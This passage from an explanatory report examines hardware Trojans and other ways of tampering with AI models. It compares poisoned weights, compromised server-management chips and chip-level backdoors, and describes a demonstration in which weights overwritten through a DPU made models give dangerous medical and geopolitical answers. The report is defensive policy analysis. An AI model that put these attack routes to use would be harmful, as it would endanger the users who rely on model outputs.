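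Governments are more likely than companies to have a motive for tampering with chips. A foundry caught sabotaging its customers' chips would probably lose most of its business, while a government could order or infiltrate a supplier without suffering that loss itself. Governments have also openly sought access to hardware. In 1993, the US National Security Agency introduced the Clipper Chip, which encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Nvidia points out that researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. The Clipper Chip was public, so it wasn't a Trojan, but it shows that at least one government wanted this kind of access and could get a chip built to provide it.

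### Cheaper ways to reach the same network

The fourth premise is the weakest. A hostile party usually wants a network to give wrong answers and doesn't care whether the cause is in the chip. There seems to be no reliable comparison of what each route of attack would cost. Reimann and colleagues call for research into the effort, tools and skills needed to insert a Trojan tailored to a particular design. The access that each route requires is easier to compare.

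| | Poisoned model | Compromised firmware or server management | Trojan built into the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | a public model repository, or the owner's weights or training data | usually a connection to a poorly protected server | design files, design tools, licensed circuits or masks |
| Time of the attack | before the owner installs the model | at any point while the server is in use | often years before the chip meets its target |
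| Removal | replace the model | close the access, then restore the firmware and weights | replace the chip |
| Known cases outside research | malicious code in uploaded models | at least one flaw that attackers have exploited | none confirmed |

An attacker can poison a model without an accomplice in a factory by changing some of its weights and uploading the result for others to download. *HAMLOCK* describes such backdoors as exceptionally easy to plant.

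Attackers can also get in through a server's management system. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators install firmware and control how the machine starts, even when the main processor is off. Security researchers at Nvidia found 18 vulnerabilities in one such system and wrote nine working exploits. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in a widely used brand of BMC software that lets an attacker bypass the login remotely. Cybersecurity News reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities three months later, reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list.

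Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight* (2024) found few reports of successful attacks on graphics processors, and its one recent example was a software flaw. A security executive it quoted said that customers can hardly take these processors offline for updates. Known flaws may therefore stay unpatched for a long time, which gives an attacker even less reason to bribe somebody at a foundry.

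Building the Trojan into the chip makes sense mainly when the attacker has no other way in. A military system might have no internet connection, run only models trained in-house and accept only signed firmware, but its owner still has to get the chips from somewhere. The Trojan also survives a full software reinstall, and the attacker can deny involvement because, as *HAMLOCK* points out, the failure looks like a random hardware fault. But the attacker must guess years ahead which chips will end up in the target. Putting the Trojan in every chip avoids the guesswork but gives every other customer a chance to find it.

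### Eclypsium's demonstration

In October 2026, Eclypsium showed that an attacker can change an AI model's answers without altering the chip. Its researchers remotely changed the weights of models running on an Nvidia platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. One model then gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

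The attack goes through a data processing unit (DPU), a chip that handles networking and other routine work for a server, or through a BMC. A DPU can read and write the server's memory without going through the main processor, so an attacker who controls it can find the weights and overwrite them. The researchers say this takes less than a minute. Lyakhov's *bootkit in front of a bootkit* had already described how Eclypsium got around the startup protection of Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU and used the DPU to attack the host server's memory.

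The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the DPU or BMC, and the server's owner must have left certain protections off. Nvidia said it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said they depend on how owners configure them. Two outside experts whom CNN consulted found the work credible, and one of them, Joe FitzPatrick, called the attack fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. Eclypsium has a commercial interest because it sells protection against such attacks, but the outside reviews and Nvidia's answer suggest that the method is real.

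The attacker changed the weights in memory (δθ in the earlier notation) while the machine was running. Every circuit worked as designed, so this was not a fabrication attack. Switching on the right protection stops the attack, and reloading the weights repairs the model, but neither would remove the Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built.

The demonstration supports the third premise because it shows that changing weights can make a language model give specific, dangerous answers. However, CNN's report gives only individual examples, with no success rate. The demonstration also weakens the fourth premise, because anyone who can reach a badly configured DPU does not need a foundry.

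### A rare disaster or everyday break-ins

The best case for taking the threat seriously holds even if attacks are rare, because it involves a government that acts once, against a target worth years of preparation. Only a few companies make the chips that run large AI models, so one altered design could reach hospitals, weapons and data centres in many countries. Owners couldn't patch it and would have to replace the chips, possibly during the crisis that the attacker had been waiting for. Trusted factories and independent checkers take years to set up, so a country that waits for a confirmed case will have neither when it needs them.

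Sceptics can accept all of this and still object to the spending. Attackers already exploit flaws in server management, the fixes are known, and many owners haven't applied them. Money spent on inspecting chips by imaging can't be spent on those fixes. An owner who buys a perfect chip but leaves the DPU unprotected gains little.

The disagreement is partly about a number that nobody knows. If a measure lowers the yearly probability of an attack by Δp, and the attack would cause a loss L, then the measure saves on average

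Δp · L

a year. Take two invented measures that each cost $1 million a year. Better server security lowers the chance of a $50 million loss from 5% to 1% and saves $2 million. Chip inspection halves the chance of a $10 billion loss. If that chance was 1 in 10,000, inspection saves $0.5 million, which is less than it costs. If it was 1 in 1,000, inspection saves $5 million and is the better choice. Nothing in the public record can distinguish between these two probabilities.

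For most owners, the sceptics have the better argument, because a company with ordinary enemies and unpatched servers should fix the servers first. Their argument is weaker for a defence ministry, which has fewer easily exploited vulnerabilities left and more capable enemies. Some measures also help against both hardware and software attacks. For example, checking the accelerator's results on a trusted processor would catch both a Trojan that swaps weights and an intruder who overwrites them in memory.

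### What governments have done

Governments have funded work on the problem without waiting for a confirmed case. Reimann and colleagues list three programmes by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and a German one that ran from 2021 to 2024. They add that no formal process has yet been established for ensuring that hardware is trustworthy across the whole supply chain.

Domestic fabrication addresses the first premise by changing who runs the factory. The 2022 US CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion in incentives for chip factories in the United States, mainly to secure supply and compete with other countries. A domestic foundry is easier for the US government to inspect and harder for a foreign government to command. But domestic fabrication doesn't protect against a Trojan already in the layout, and a foreign government can still recruit someone who works at the foundry.

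Other rules concern systems already in use. According to Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, a US presidential memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, aims to stop any company or foreign adversary from disabling, degrading or modifying, without authorisation, a system that soldiers depend on. Because the wording includes companies, it covers suppliers as well as intruders.

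The most disputed proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling AI chips to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported that the version a House committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 required neither tracking hardware nor remote shutdown. Critics and supporters nevertheless often discuss the bill as a mandate for tracking circuits. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists inspections, sworn statements and location signals from the chip as ways to comply.

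The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put it in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century. If the measure became law, the Commerce Department would have to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

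Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. However, the proof relies on a secret key inside the chip, and Skorobogatov and Woods showed that such keys can sometimes be extracted.

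A US semiconductor industry group that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas data centres to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports where chips are (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). In 2025, Nvidia had defended such software as optional and under the user's control. It now requires some customers to run the software, though it still does so openly.

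The bill does nothing against Trojans, because knowing where a chip is doesn't show whether it computes correctly. It may also have increased suspicion, since the Chinese regulator cited American calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia. Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027, under which an advanced processor would have to verify a licence before connecting. An attacker who stole the keys used to sign the licences, or took over the server that issues them, could then disable chips without inserting a Trojan.
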